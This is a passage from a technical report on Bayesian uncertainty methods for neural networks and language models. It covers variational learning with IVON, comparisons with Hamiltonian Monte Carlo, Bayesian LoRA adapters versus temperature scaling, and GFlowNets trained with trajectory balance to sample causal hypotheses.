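In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) describe the largest variational runs found for this report. They used IVON to train two 7-billion-parameter language models, first by fine-tuning on about 2 million examples and then by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times and learns from the difference between its right and wrong answers, so it learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. Venkatkrishna and colleagues drew several sets of weights from IVON's distribution so that the attempts came from slightly different networks and varied more.

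The best version raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 43.0% to 44.0% for one model and from 45.4% to 46.9% for the other, but training took about one and a half times as long. The distribution provided useful variety, but the experiment did not test whether it resembled a posterior.

IVON seems to have learned where to centre the distribution but very little about which weights the data constrained. After fine-tuning, fewer than 8% of the curvature values on one model had moved more than 10% from their shared starting value. IVON computes each weight's spread from its curvature, so more than nine in ten weights still had almost the same spread as at the start. Venkatkrishna and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning was too short and that learning the curvature during pretraining might work better, but they lacked the resources to test this. The spread did matter during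 reinforcement learning, where replacing IVON's learned noise with fixed, equal noise for every weight made the method worse than the standard one.

The overall width of the distribution was set by tuning $\lambda$. For one of the models, a $\lambda$ of one billion worked best. The noise was strong enough to make training collapse at a tenth of that value, and the score fell below the standard method's at ten times that value. Such tuning is common. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025), which applies IVON to LoRA, sets $\lambda$ by hand to 500,000 or 1,000,000, depending on the dataset. But under Bayes' rule the width of the posterior isn't a free choice, because the prior and the likelihood determine it.

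### How close the Gaussian comes to the posterior

Judging an approximation requires comparing it with the exact posterior, or something near it. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) computed such a reference for small networks in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that simulates a particle sliding over a landscape whose valleys are the probable settings of the weights. Given unlimited time, its samples follow the exact posterior. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their run took as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

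They then checked how closely methods that use less compute reproduced HMC's predictions. Agreement is the share of test images on which a method's top answer matches HMC's. Total variation is the average distance between the method's class probabilities and HMC's, and it is zero when they are identical. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained separately from different random starts, here 50 of them.

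| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (one run against two others) | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Variational inference, diagonal Gaussian | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single network, SGD | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The Gaussian was a little under halfway from a single network to HMC, as measured by total variation. The deep ensemble was about two thirds of the way, even though many researchers don't count ensembles as Bayesian.

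The variational method in this comparison was older than IVON, so IVON may do better. An early version of IVON won a 2021 competition in which entrants tried to match HMC's predictions. But the winning entry combined five separately trained Gaussians, and its top answer matched HMC's on 78.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images. It is hard to tell how much closer it could have come, because Shen and colleagues do not report how well two HMC runs agreed on that test.

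A better optimizer can find a better diagonal Gaussian, but even the best one is limited by its shape. Izmailov and colleagues plotted slices through the posterior and saw irregular regions with what looked like several separate peaks, which one bell curve per weight cannot reproduce. A single diagonal Gaussian therefore fails the fifth requirement, as the health officer's approximation did, because its error stops falling once the optimizer has found the best fit. Adding more Gaussians, as the competition entry did, is one way to reduce the error further.

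HMC is not a perfect reference either. On CIFAR-10, about 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard test of whether separate runs had covered the same range of values, but some individual weights failed it badly. HMC is therefore more reliable for the posterior's predictions than for its shape. Izmailov and colleagues add that nobody can rule out an undiscovered region that holds most of the probability, and even 60 million passes through the data do not remove that possibility.

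### The cold posterior dispute

In 2020 Florian Wenzel and colleagues raised a different worry, that even the exact weight posterior might predict badly. They studied a family of sharpened or flattened posteriors,

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T},$$

where the temperature $T$ is 1 for the ordinary posterior and lower for a sharper, "cold" one. In their experiments the ordinary posterior did worse than a single network trained with SGD, and cold posteriors did much better. If the prior and likelihood were right, sharpening should not help. They suspected the standard prior, which gives every weight the same bell curve around zero.

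Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image, such as shifted or mirrored ones. Augmentation effectively gives the network more data than the likelihood accounts for, and a sharper posterior compensates. When they switched augmentation off in Wenzel's own code, the effect disappeared. On film reviews, without augmentation, a temperature of 1 gave the best accuracy of those they tried. The prior seemed to matter little, since three differently shaped priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%.

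This reply weakens the claim that Bayesian neural networks generally need cold posteriors, but its evidence comes from small networks. Engineers also still choose a temperature in practice when they tune $\lambda$ in the variational objective. Doubling $\lambda$ has the same effect as counting every training example twice, which sharpens the distribution. If they tune $\lambda$ until a language model trains well, the result no longer approximates the posterior that the data and the prior define.

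### Why good calibration is not enough

Most tests of Bayesian methods on large networks measure calibration, because nobody can run HMC at that size. But a method can be well calibrated and still have a poor posterior. Shen and colleagues' tests of twelve starting values for IVON's curvature on CIFAR-10 include an extreme example. With the lowest value, the network did no better than guessing, getting 9.9% of the images right. Yet its calibration error, 0.003, was the lowest of the twelve, because it gave each of the ten classes a probability of about 10% and was right about 10% of the time.

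Among the networks in that test that learned to classify well, calibration error ranged from 0.007 to 0.110, depending on the starting curvature. The exact posterior doesn't depend on the starting curvature, which only sets where the optimizer begins, so much of the good calibration came from choosing a good value for it.

In the HMC study, the diagonal Gaussian and the deep ensemble were the best calibrated methods on CIFAR-10. HMC was underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its stated probabilities implied. So the Gaussian was better calibrated than the posterior it was meant to approximate, even though its predictions were further from HMC's than those of any other approximate Bayesian method in the study. This is possible because an exact posterior is sure to be calibrated only when the prior and likelihood match how the data arise, and there is no reason to expect a Gaussian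 prior over weights to meet that condition.

A closer approximation to the posterior can also be less reliable on unfamiliar data. When Izmailov and colleagues tested the same networks on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs, HMC's average accuracy fell to 70.9%, compared with 75.4% for the diagonal Gaussian. A guardrail would often have to judge requests unlike anything in its training data, so this result counts against relying on even a very accurate posterior over weights.

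Errors can go unnoticed in a calibration test because calibration is an average over one set of questions. If the health officer were tested over many towns with questions only about markets, she would appear well calibrated even if she wrongly treated the well and the market as independent. Her mistake would show up only in questions about both sources together.

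## What does Bayesian fine-tuning add to a large language model?

Most Bayesian work on large language models treats the pretrained weights as fixed and computes a posterior only over a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) argue that Bayesian methods have most to offer in fine-tuning. Pretrained models are already reasonably well calibrated, while fine-tuned ones tend to be overconfident, probably because they learn from far less data. Fine-tuning also takes little enough computing power to leave some for Bayesian inference.

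### How LoRA makes a weight posterior affordable

Llama-2 7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, contains many square weight matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights each. LoRA freezes such a matrix, $W_0$, and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \text{ is } 4096 \times 8, \quad A \text{ is } 8 \times 4096.$$

Only $A$ and $B$ change during fine-tuning. Together they have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many as $W_0$. $B$ starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins with exactly the pretrained model. Engineers usually add these matrices, together called an adapter, to only some parts of the network. Yang and colleagues report a total of roughly 6 million added weights for their version of Llama-2 7B, less than a thousandth of the model.

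A diagonal Gaussian over the whole model would need 7 billion standard deviations, while one over the adapter needs 6 million. A full Gaussian is still out of reach, because 6 million weights form about 18 trillion pairs. With $\Delta$ for the adapter and $D$ for the fine-tuning data, the posterior predictive becomes

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W_0, \Delta)\,p(\Delta \mid D)\,d\Delta.$$

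The average runs over adapters only. Every network in it has the same $W_0$.

### Three ways to approximate the adapter's posterior

Laplace-LoRA, the method of Yang and colleagues, is applied after ordinary fine-tuning. It measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained adapter and fits a Gaussian there, narrower where the curvature is higher. For the single weight used earlier to explain IVON, with a curvature of 4 and 25 training examples, it gives the same standard deviation as IVON, 0.1. The loss in that example was a perfect parabola, but on a real network the fit describes only the area right around the point where training stopped.

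Laplace-LoRA also records some of the correlations between weights. It approximates each layer's curvature by combining two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. In an adapter, one of the two would be as large as the frozen matrix, so Yang and colleagues store that one in compressed form. Fitting the approximation takes one more pass through the training data, which should add about 1% to the training time, and uses 1% to 5% more memory.

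To make predictions, Laplace-LoRA treats the network's output as a linear function of the adapter's weights. The Gaussian over weights then becomes a Gaussian over the scores of the possible answers, which is easy to sample. This step is slow, taking about 4.4 times as long as ordinary LoRA in Lin, Guan and colleagues' comparison in *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026). According to *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, the step can also require a prohibitive amount of memory when a model must choose its next word from a whole vocabulary instead of from a few answer letters.

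*BLoB* (Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation; Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) learns the mean and the spread together during fine-tuning, by gradient descent on the variational objective. It gives each weight in $A$ a distribution and each weight in $B$ a single value. If both matrices were noisy, the product $BA$ would fluctuate wildly early in training, when $B$ should be close to zero. For the layer above, BLoB stores 98,304 numbers instead of 65,536. It predicts by averaging ten sampled networks, which takes ten passes. Lin and colleagues found that BLoB lengthened training by about 11% and made prediction 6.3 times as computationally demanding, even with only four samples.

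IVON-LoRA keeps ordinary LoRA but replaces the AdamW optimizer with IVON. It learns a mean and a spread for every weight in both LoRA matrices, which comes to 131,072 numbers for the same layer. Prediction can use the means alone, in one pass, or average the outputs from ten samples of the weights. After training, the method sets to zero the 10% of weights in each matrix that have the largest spread, on the grounds that they matter least. IVON's own computation adds 1.5 milliseconds to a training step of 167 milliseconds.

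### The comparison on Llama-3.2-3B

*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* tests all three methods on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using six datasets of multiple-choice or true/false questions about common sense, school science and short passages of text. The model answers with a single token, such as "B" or "True". The table gives averages over the six datasets, with five runs on each.

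| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 |
| BLoB, means only | 80.1% | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 |
| IVON-LoRA, means only | 80.8% | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| IVON-LoRA, ten samples | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 |

Negative log-likelihood is the usual training loss, averaged here over the test questions, so lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over four answers would score 1.39. The AdamW model answers four in five questions correctly but scores worse than this, because it is often almost certain when it is wrong. All the Bayesian methods remove most of this overconfidence.

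BLoB has the best calibration and IVON-LoRA the best accuracy. IVON-LoRA is no more accurate with ten posterior samples than with the posterior mean alone, so its gain must come from how it trains or from the pruning afterwards, not from averaging over a posterior. The gain was 3.3 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, a small set of science questions, but on BoolQ, the largest dataset, IVON-LoRA was 0.7 points less accurate than AdamW.

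An earlier test on Llama-2 7B gave similar results. In *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024) found that IVON's means raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.9% and lowered calibration error from 0.218 to 0.172. Using ten posterior samples instead lowered the error further, to 0.106, but reduced accuracy to 77.8%. Stochastic weight averaging, a baseline that averages the weights ordinary training passes through, reached 77.2% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.131 in a single pass. It was therefore better calibrated than IVON's means, without estimating a posterior.

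Cong and colleagues write that nobody fully understands why IVON works so well here. They suspect that it prevents overfitting on small datasets by favouring flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. A result from the later comparison fits this explanation. When Laplace-LoRA ignored correlations between weights and added independent noise to each weight of an adapter trained with AdamW, accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 72.5% to 61.8%. IVON also adds independent noise to each weight, but it does so from the start of training, and its accuracy does not fall sharply.

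IVON-LoRA's distribution is also much narrower than Bayes' rule would make it. Each of the six datasets has fewer than 10,000 training examples, but with the hand-set values of $\lambda$, every example counts at least 50 times. BLoB also reweights its divergence term. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) goes further and turns a finished adapter into a distribution without more training. The method searches for the most noise that keeps performance on a reference dataset within a chosen tolerance. This is a sensible way to make a model less confident, but the width of the resulting distribution depends on the tolerance as well as the evidence.

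### How much a single number can do

Temperature scaling is a much simpler way to reduce overconfidence. It divides the scores that a trained model gives to the possible answers by one number, the temperature, which is chosen using held-out questions. (Unlike the temperature of a cold posterior, this temperature applies to the model's answers.) If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.95, a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.81. Accuracy doesn't change, because the ranking of the answers stays the same.

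The comparison on Llama-3.2-3B did not include temperature scaling, which Yang and colleagues had called "very competitive" in 2023. On the small version of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, temperature scaling lowered the calibration error of Llama-2 7B from 0.308 to 0.128, while Laplace-LoRA lowered it to 0.078. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did better, with an error of 0.046 compared with 0.075 for Laplace-LoRA.

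In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions often used in this research, a temperature-scaled adapter performed about as well as BLoB and the training-free method on every measure of uncertainty at every model size. The methods were also nearly equal in accuracy, which depended mostly on the base model's existing knowledge. This was also true of accuracy on some other popular tests. On ARC-Challenge, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so there was little for an adapter to learn or be uncertain about.

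Samplawski and colleagues then varied the amount of training data, using nested versions of WinoGrande. The Bayesian methods gave better probabilities than ordinary fine-tuning when data were scarce, but the difference disappeared as the training set grew. A posterior over an adapter's weights should behave this way, since more data leave less doubt about them. The benefit is therefore greatest for small, specialised datasets. Samplawski and colleagues recommend that anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier collect some held-out questions and fit a temperature.

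A weight posterior, unlike a temperature, can show how much networks sampled from it disagree. Suppose two sampled networks both give an answer a probability of 0.5. In another case, one gives it 0.99 and the other 0.01. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but the disagreement in the second suggests that more training data would help. A single network with a temperature would give 0.5 in both cases.

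Active learning, in which a model helps to choose its own training examples, can use this disagreement. Samplawski and colleagues tested this on the task of matching a plotted curve to its equation. They began with ten labelled examples and repeatedly added the ten on which the sampled networks disagreed most or, for the single-network methods, the ten with the most uncertain predictions. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA ended up giving higher probabilities to the right answers than the single networks did. This is the clearest advantage for Bayesian adapters in the benchmark.

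*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that a temperature fitted to one dataset transfers poorly to others, so unfamiliar questions are a harder test for temperature scaling. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on OpenBookQA and tested it on computer science, engineering, law and health. Ordinary fine-tuning gave calibration errors of 0.34 to 0.38. Temperature scaling reduced them to between 0.16 and 0.23, and Lin's Bayesian method had even lower errors in every subject except engineering. But when Samplawski and colleagues added noise to medical images, temperature scaling again did about as well as the Bayesian methods.

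Bayesian fine-tuning can make a model less confident on unfamiliar questions without making it more accurate. The Llama-3.2-3B study tested adapters trained on OpenBookQA on college-level science and mathematics. IVON-LoRA with ten samples lowered the calibration error from 0.342 to 0.120, but its accuracy was 41.8%, against 42.1% for AdamW. Its negative log-likelihood was 1.27, only a little better than the 1.39 that results from giving four answers equal probability. The training had mostly lowered the model's confidence to reflect that it was guessing.

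### Larger models and longer answers

The largest models given a Bayesian adapter so far appear to be Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Lin and colleagues fine-tuned for competition mathematics. The second has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. Their method generates $A$ and $B$ from much smaller random matrices, typically nine by nine. A learned transformation allows the distribution to be non-Gaussian. Training takes about 1.2 times as long as ordinary LoRA.

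| Model and method | Accuracy of final answer | Calibration error on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary fine-tuning | 49.8% | 0.122 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, temperature scaling | 49.9% | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BLoB | 47.2% | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Bayesian-LoRA | 51.1% | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary fine-tuning | 61.8% | 0.090 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, temperature scaling | 61.7% | 0.089 |
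| Qwen3-30B-A3B, BLoB | 60.4% | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Bayesian-LoRA | 61.9% | 0.063 |

Temperature scaling achieved little here, so its success on multiple-choice questions may not carry over to long answers. However, Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which teaches a model to be slightly less than certain of the training answers and can improve calibration by itself. In their commonsense tests, the figures for ordinary fine-tuning and temperature scaling are almost identical to those Yang and colleagues published in 2023. Some of the reported advantage in those tests, which includes an 84% cut in calibration error on WinoGrande, may therefore come from the smoothing.

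The calibration errors in the table are for the written reasoning, and a model can be well calibrated about the next word of a solution without being well calibrated about whether the solution is right. There was also little room for improvement on ordinary text. When Lin and colleagues tested next-word prediction on Wikipedia articles, the error fell from 0.0148 to 0.0141.

*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* uses the posterior differently, to produce varied attempts at a problem. It fine-tunes Qwen-2.5-3B on school mathematics problems, generates 32 solutions to each and takes the most common answer. AdamW reached 66.9% accuracy, the mean of IVON's distribution over weights reached 68.3%, and four networks sampled from that distribution reached 68.7%. With 512 solutions from 64 sampled networks, the lead over AdamW grew to 3.7 percentage points. The methods performed about equally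 well on a test of writing short Python programs. These experiments measure whether varied networks find better answers, not whether the model's stated probabilities are correct.

### One mode or several

Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and IVON-LoRA each describe one region of good adapters. *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (Dold, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B several times from different random starts to look for others. The loss rose sharply along a straight line between trained adapters, so a Gaussian around one adapter would not reach another. However, the path could be bent to keep the loss much lower. The good adapters therefore seem to lie along curved valleys, which no single Gaussian can represent.

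Methods that cover only one mode do surprisingly well on the standard tests, although a missing mode would be dangerous in Scientist AI. Wang and colleagues found that an ensemble of three separately trained adapters reduced calibration error only slightly on the small version of WinoGrande, from 0.298 to 0.285, while BLoB, a single-mode method, reached 0.094. Samplawski and colleagues also found that samples from the better single-mode methods often beat an ensemble of ten.

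Dold and colleagues reached a more favourable view of multiple modes. Performance generally improved as they added separately trained adapters, and averaging along the curves between adapters matched or beat averaging the adapters alone. But the differences from BLoB were small. On the medium version of WinoGrande, for example, three adapters reached 83.5% accuracy and BLoB reached 82.8%. Dold and colleagues chose a model with 7 billion parameters partly because larger ones already answer these questions confidently, which leaves an adapter little uncertainty to represent. The questions are too easy to show whether a missing mode would matter on a hard one.

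They also had to depart from Bayes' rule to get good results. Weighting each point on a curve by its likelihood made the average overconfident, and equal weights worked better. They attribute this to the likelihood weights counting the data twice, since training had already used it to place the curve.

### The frozen model

Recent methods mostly try to make the random part of the model smaller or more flexible. ScalaBL, an earlier method from Samplawski's group, randomises only eight numbers for each adapted matrix. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) likewise compresses the space of adapters because existing methods remain resource-intensive, and *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) averages over ten random on/off masks. In *BaLoRA*, Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026) let the amount of noise depend on the input. On a task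 predicting an electronic property of porous materials, this noise tracked the model's errors better than an ensemble of adapters did. But the posterior over weights given the training data doesn't change with the question, so noise that does is better understood as a learned signal of uncertainty.

None of these changes makes the pretrained weights uncertain. In BLoB, where $B$ is fixed after training, every sampled network changes the output of an adapted layer along the same eight directions out of 4,096. The method represents uncertainty about how far to move along those directions, but not about anything the model learned in pretraining, the source of nearly all its knowledge.

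Suppose the health officer fine-tunes a language model on the town's case records, and the model has wrongly learned in pretraining that fevers of this kind never spread through food. Ten networks sampled from the adapter's posterior may all predict that the market is safe, but their agreement is not strong evidence because they all started with the same mistake. If the records contain little that contradicts it, fine-tuning will not correct it, and the spread of the adapter's weights will not reveal it. Training more adapters from new random starts wouldn't help much either, because each would use the same frozen model.

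## How can a network learn to sample explanations in proportion to their probability?

Bayesian adapters represent uncertainty in a network's weights. A GFlowNet, or generative flow network, has a single setting of its weights after training and represents uncertainty in the distribution of its outputs. Each run builds one object, such as a theory about the fever, and the network learns to build each object with probability proportional to a given unnormalised score. The health officer could read each theory as a claim about the town.

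Most generative networks learn from examples of what they should produce, but nobody has a supply of theories drawn from the posterior. The officer can still score any theory by multiplying its prior by its likelihood, and a GFlowNet learns from such scores alone. *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026), a review of methods for learning graphs, draws the same distinction between GFlowNets and other graph generators, which learn to imitate observed graphs.

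Researchers call the score a reward, a term from reinforcement learning, but a GFlowNet isn't meant to maximise it. A system that did would always name the well, while a GFlowNet should name the well alone only four times in ten.

### Building a theory one step at a time

A GFlowNet builds an object through a series of states, each a partly built object. The officer's network could start from an empty state, decide whether the well is a source, and then decide whether the market is. The path from the empty state to a finished theory is a trajectory. The network's forward policy gives the probability of each next step, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps taken gives the probability of the trajectory.

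Multiplying the four unnormalised weights from the fever example by 100 gives 1 for "neither", 4 for "well only", 3 for "market only" and 2 for "both", with a total, $Z$, of 10. We can picture ten litres of water entering at the empty state and splitting at each decision so that every theory receives as many litres as its weight. The two theories that include the well receive 4 + 2 = 6 litres, so the network should choose the well with probability 0.6. Of those 6 litres, 2 go on to "both", so it should then add the market with probability 1/3. Without the well, 3 of the remaining 4 litres go to "market only", so it should add the market with probability 3/4.

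| Theory | Decision on the well | Decision on the market | Probability of the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 1/4 | 0.1 |
| Well only | 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.4 |
| Market only | 0.4 | 3/4 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.2 |

The results match the posterior exactly. The second decision depends on the first, so the policy can represent that probably only one source was at work. The officer's earlier approximation could not represent this because it treated the two sources as independent.

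Finding the right probabilities was easy here because there were few enough theories to add up their weights on each branch. With thirty possible sources, the first branch alone would contain more than half a billion theories, so the network has to learn the probability of taking each branch without computing those sums.

### Learning without knowing the total

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed the loss that many GFlowNets now use. The network learns its forward policy $P_F$ together with one extra number, $Z_\theta$, which is its estimate of the total. When each theory can be built in only one way, the loss for a trajectory $\tau$ that ends in theory $x$ with unnormalised weight $R(x)$ is

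$$\mathcal{L}(\tau) = \left(\ln \frac{Z_\theta \, P_F(\tau)}{R(x)}\right)^2 .$$

Suppose the officer's network starts with $Z_\theta$ = 1 and a uniform policy that gives every theory probability 0.25. The loss on "well only" is then (ln(1 × 0.25 / 4))² = (ln 0.0625)², or about 7.69. The ratio inside the logarithm is below 1, so a training step raises both $Z_\theta$ and the probabilities of the two decisions that led to this theory. After training, the ratio is 10 × 0.4 / 4 = 1 and the loss is 0, and the other three theories also have a ratio of 1 and a loss of 0.

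Training improves the estimated total $Z_\theta$ and the policy together. If the policy stayed uniform, the average loss would be lowest at $Z_\theta = 8.85$. The ratio would then be 2.2 for "neither" and 0.55 for "well only", so further training would make the network build "neither" less often and "well only" more often.

The learned total, $Z_\theta$, is too low until the policy is right. For a given policy, $\ln Z_\theta$ settles below the logarithm of the true total by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy's distribution and the target (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *One Proposal for Every Margin*). For the uniform policy, that divergence is 0.12, the difference between ln 10 and ln 8.85.

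### Several routes to the same theory

Many objects can be built in more than one order. Suppose the officer's network may name sources in any order and stop at any point. It can now reach "both" by naming either the well or the market first. With the loss above, training would push each route towards the full weight of 2, and "both" would come up one time in three instead of one time in five. The problem grows quickly with complexity. A diagram with ten arrows can be drawn in 10!, or 3,628,800, different orders, so the network would sample complicated theories far too often and simple ones too rarely.

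A backward policy corrects for this. For any state, it gives a probability to each step that could have come last. A common choice is to treat them all as equally probable, so for "both" the last source added is the well with probability 1/2. The full trajectory balance loss, for a trajectory with states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n = x$, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau) = \left(\ln \frac{Z_\theta \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1})}{R(x) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)}\right)^2 .$$

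In the fever example, the policy with zero loss has three options at the first step. It stops with probability 0.1, adds the well with probability 0.5, or adds the market with probability 0.4. After the well, it adds the market with probability 0.2, and after the market, it adds the well with probability 0.25. The two routes to "both" have probabilities of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, which add up to 0.2.

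The proof that zero loss means exact sampling takes only a few lines. If the loss is zero on every trajectory, then for each one

$$Z_\theta \, P_F(\tau) = R(x)\, P_B(\tau \mid x).$$

Summing over all the routes that end in $x$ turns the left side into $Z_\theta$ times the total probability of building $x$. The right side becomes $R(x)$, because the backward probabilities of these routes add up to 1. The network therefore builds $x$ with probability $R(x)/Z_\theta$. These probabilities add up to 1 over all $x$, so $Z_\theta$ equals the true total of $R(x)$.

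This is close to what the 2026 Scientist AI design requires of a training objective. The loss can be computed on any trajectory without knowing the posterior, and it reaches zero everywhere only when the network samples from the posterior. However, the guarantee holds only if the loss is zero on every possible trajectory, including those the network never takes during training.

When each object has only one route, as when a language model writes a text one token at a time, every backward probability is 1 and the loss reduces to its simpler form.

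### How GFlowNets relate to variational inference

The network can choose its training trajectories with its own forward policy, which is called on-policy training. In that case, a GFlowNet with a fixed backward policy is doing a form of variational inference. On average, the gradient of its loss with respect to the forward policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_F}\big[\nabla \mathcal{L}(\tau)\big] = 2\,\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_F \,\|\, P^*\big), \qquad P^*(\tau) = \frac{R(x)\,P_B(\tau \mid x)}{Z}.$$

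Here $P^*$ is the ideal distribution over trajectories. Differentiating the squared logarithm gives twice the log ratio times the gradient of $\ln P_F(\tau)$. Differentiating the divergence gives half of that, plus terms that average to zero because the policy's probabilities add up to 1. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) extends the equivalence to a family of divergences by using different losses.

The divergence takes the policy's distribution first and the target second, and in that order an approximation can drop an entire mode with little increase in the divergence. The policy can represent a much richer family of distributions than the diagonal Gaussians used for network weights, because each step can depend on all the earlier ones, but on-policy training can still miss modes.

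GFlowNets have an advantage in off-policy training, where the trajectories come from a policy other than the one being trained. Their target stays the same whichever trajectories the network trains on, as long as every trajectory has some chance of being chosen. A variational method has to correct for the difference between the policies by weighting each trajectory by its probability under the current policy, divided by its probability under the exploring one. Suppose the officer's network gives "market only" a probability of one in a million, and an exploring policy picks it one time in four. The correction multiplies what the network learns from that theory by 0.000004, so the theory's probability stays very low. In other cases the weights are very large and make training unstable.

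Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, measured the difference on causal graphs small enough that they could compute the exact posterior. They generated 100 observations from a random graph, few enough to leave many rival explanations, and trained a sampler in five ways. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the exact posterior, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. Detailed balance is a related loss that checks one construction step at a time.

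| Training method | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Detailed balance, off-policy | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 |
| Variational, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 |
| Variational, off-policy | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 |

The two on-policy methods perform almost equally, as expected from their shared gradient. Both are already far from the posterior at five variables. Exploration makes the GFlowNet nearly exact but the variational method worse. Most of the GFlowNet's advantage in this test therefore comes from its ability to learn from trajectories sampled from a different policy.

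### Sampling causal graphs

The graphs in that experiment are Bayesian networks, diagrams in which an arrow runs from one variable to another that depends directly on it, and the arrows never form a loop. Under suitable assumptions, each arrow represents a direct cause, so each graph is a small causal theory. A posterior over graphs is then a posterior over hypotheses, the kind Scientist AI needs.

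Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, introduced the first sampler of this kind, DAG-GFlowNet. It starts with no arrows and adds one at a time, ruling out any arrow that would close a loop, until it chooses to stop. The reward of a graph $G$ is its prior times its likelihood. The training condition compares each graph with a graph $G'$ that has one more arrow:

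$$R(G')\,P_B(G \mid G')\,P_F(\text{stop} \mid G) = R(G)\,P_F(G' \mid G)\,P_F(\text{stop} \mid G').$$

The fever policy meets the same condition. When the network adds the market to "well only", the left side is 2 × 1/2 × 0.8 and the right side is 4 × 0.2 × 1, so both equal 0.8. Training needs only the ratio of two scores, so the total cancels. For graphs, this ratio takes little computation, because a new arrow changes only the part of the score for the variable it points to.

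Five variables allow 29,281 graphs, few enough to score them all and compute the exact posterior. Deleu and colleagues compared this posterior with DAG-GFlowNet's samples on 20 simulated datasets. The two agreed closely on the probability of each arrow, the probability of each directed path, and which variables carry direct information about which others.

For larger graphs, Deleu and colleagues compared the samples with the graph that had generated the data. With 20 variables, DAG-GFlowNet was competitive with two Markov chain Monte Carlo samplers, two variational methods (DiBS and BCD Nets), and two methods that refit a single graph to resampled data. With 50 variables it remained competitive, but its results varied more. The researchers suspect the network was underfitting, which would mean it no longer met the training condition closely enough to match the posterior.

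Results were less clear on real measurements of 11 proteins in individual human immune cells. Biologists have proposed a reference graph with 17 arrows for these proteins. Each method's score is the probability that it ranks an arrow in this graph above an arrow outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. With 853 observations and no interventions, DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.541 and the other six methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548. None did much better than guessing, although the reference graph may be incomplete.

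A second version of the data included experiments in which researchers had altered the activity of particular proteins. On this data, DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.700, compared with 0.665 for a Markov chain method. An earlier study that computed the exact arrow probabilities scored 0.816, so DAG-GFlowNet fell well short of the exact posterior's score even with 11 variables.

The 1,000 graphs drawn from BCD Nets on the first protein dataset included only two distinct graphs. DAG-GFlowNet produced many different graphs, including sets of graphs that observational data can't distinguish, all of which matter when choosing an intervention.

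### Sampling a graph together with its numbers

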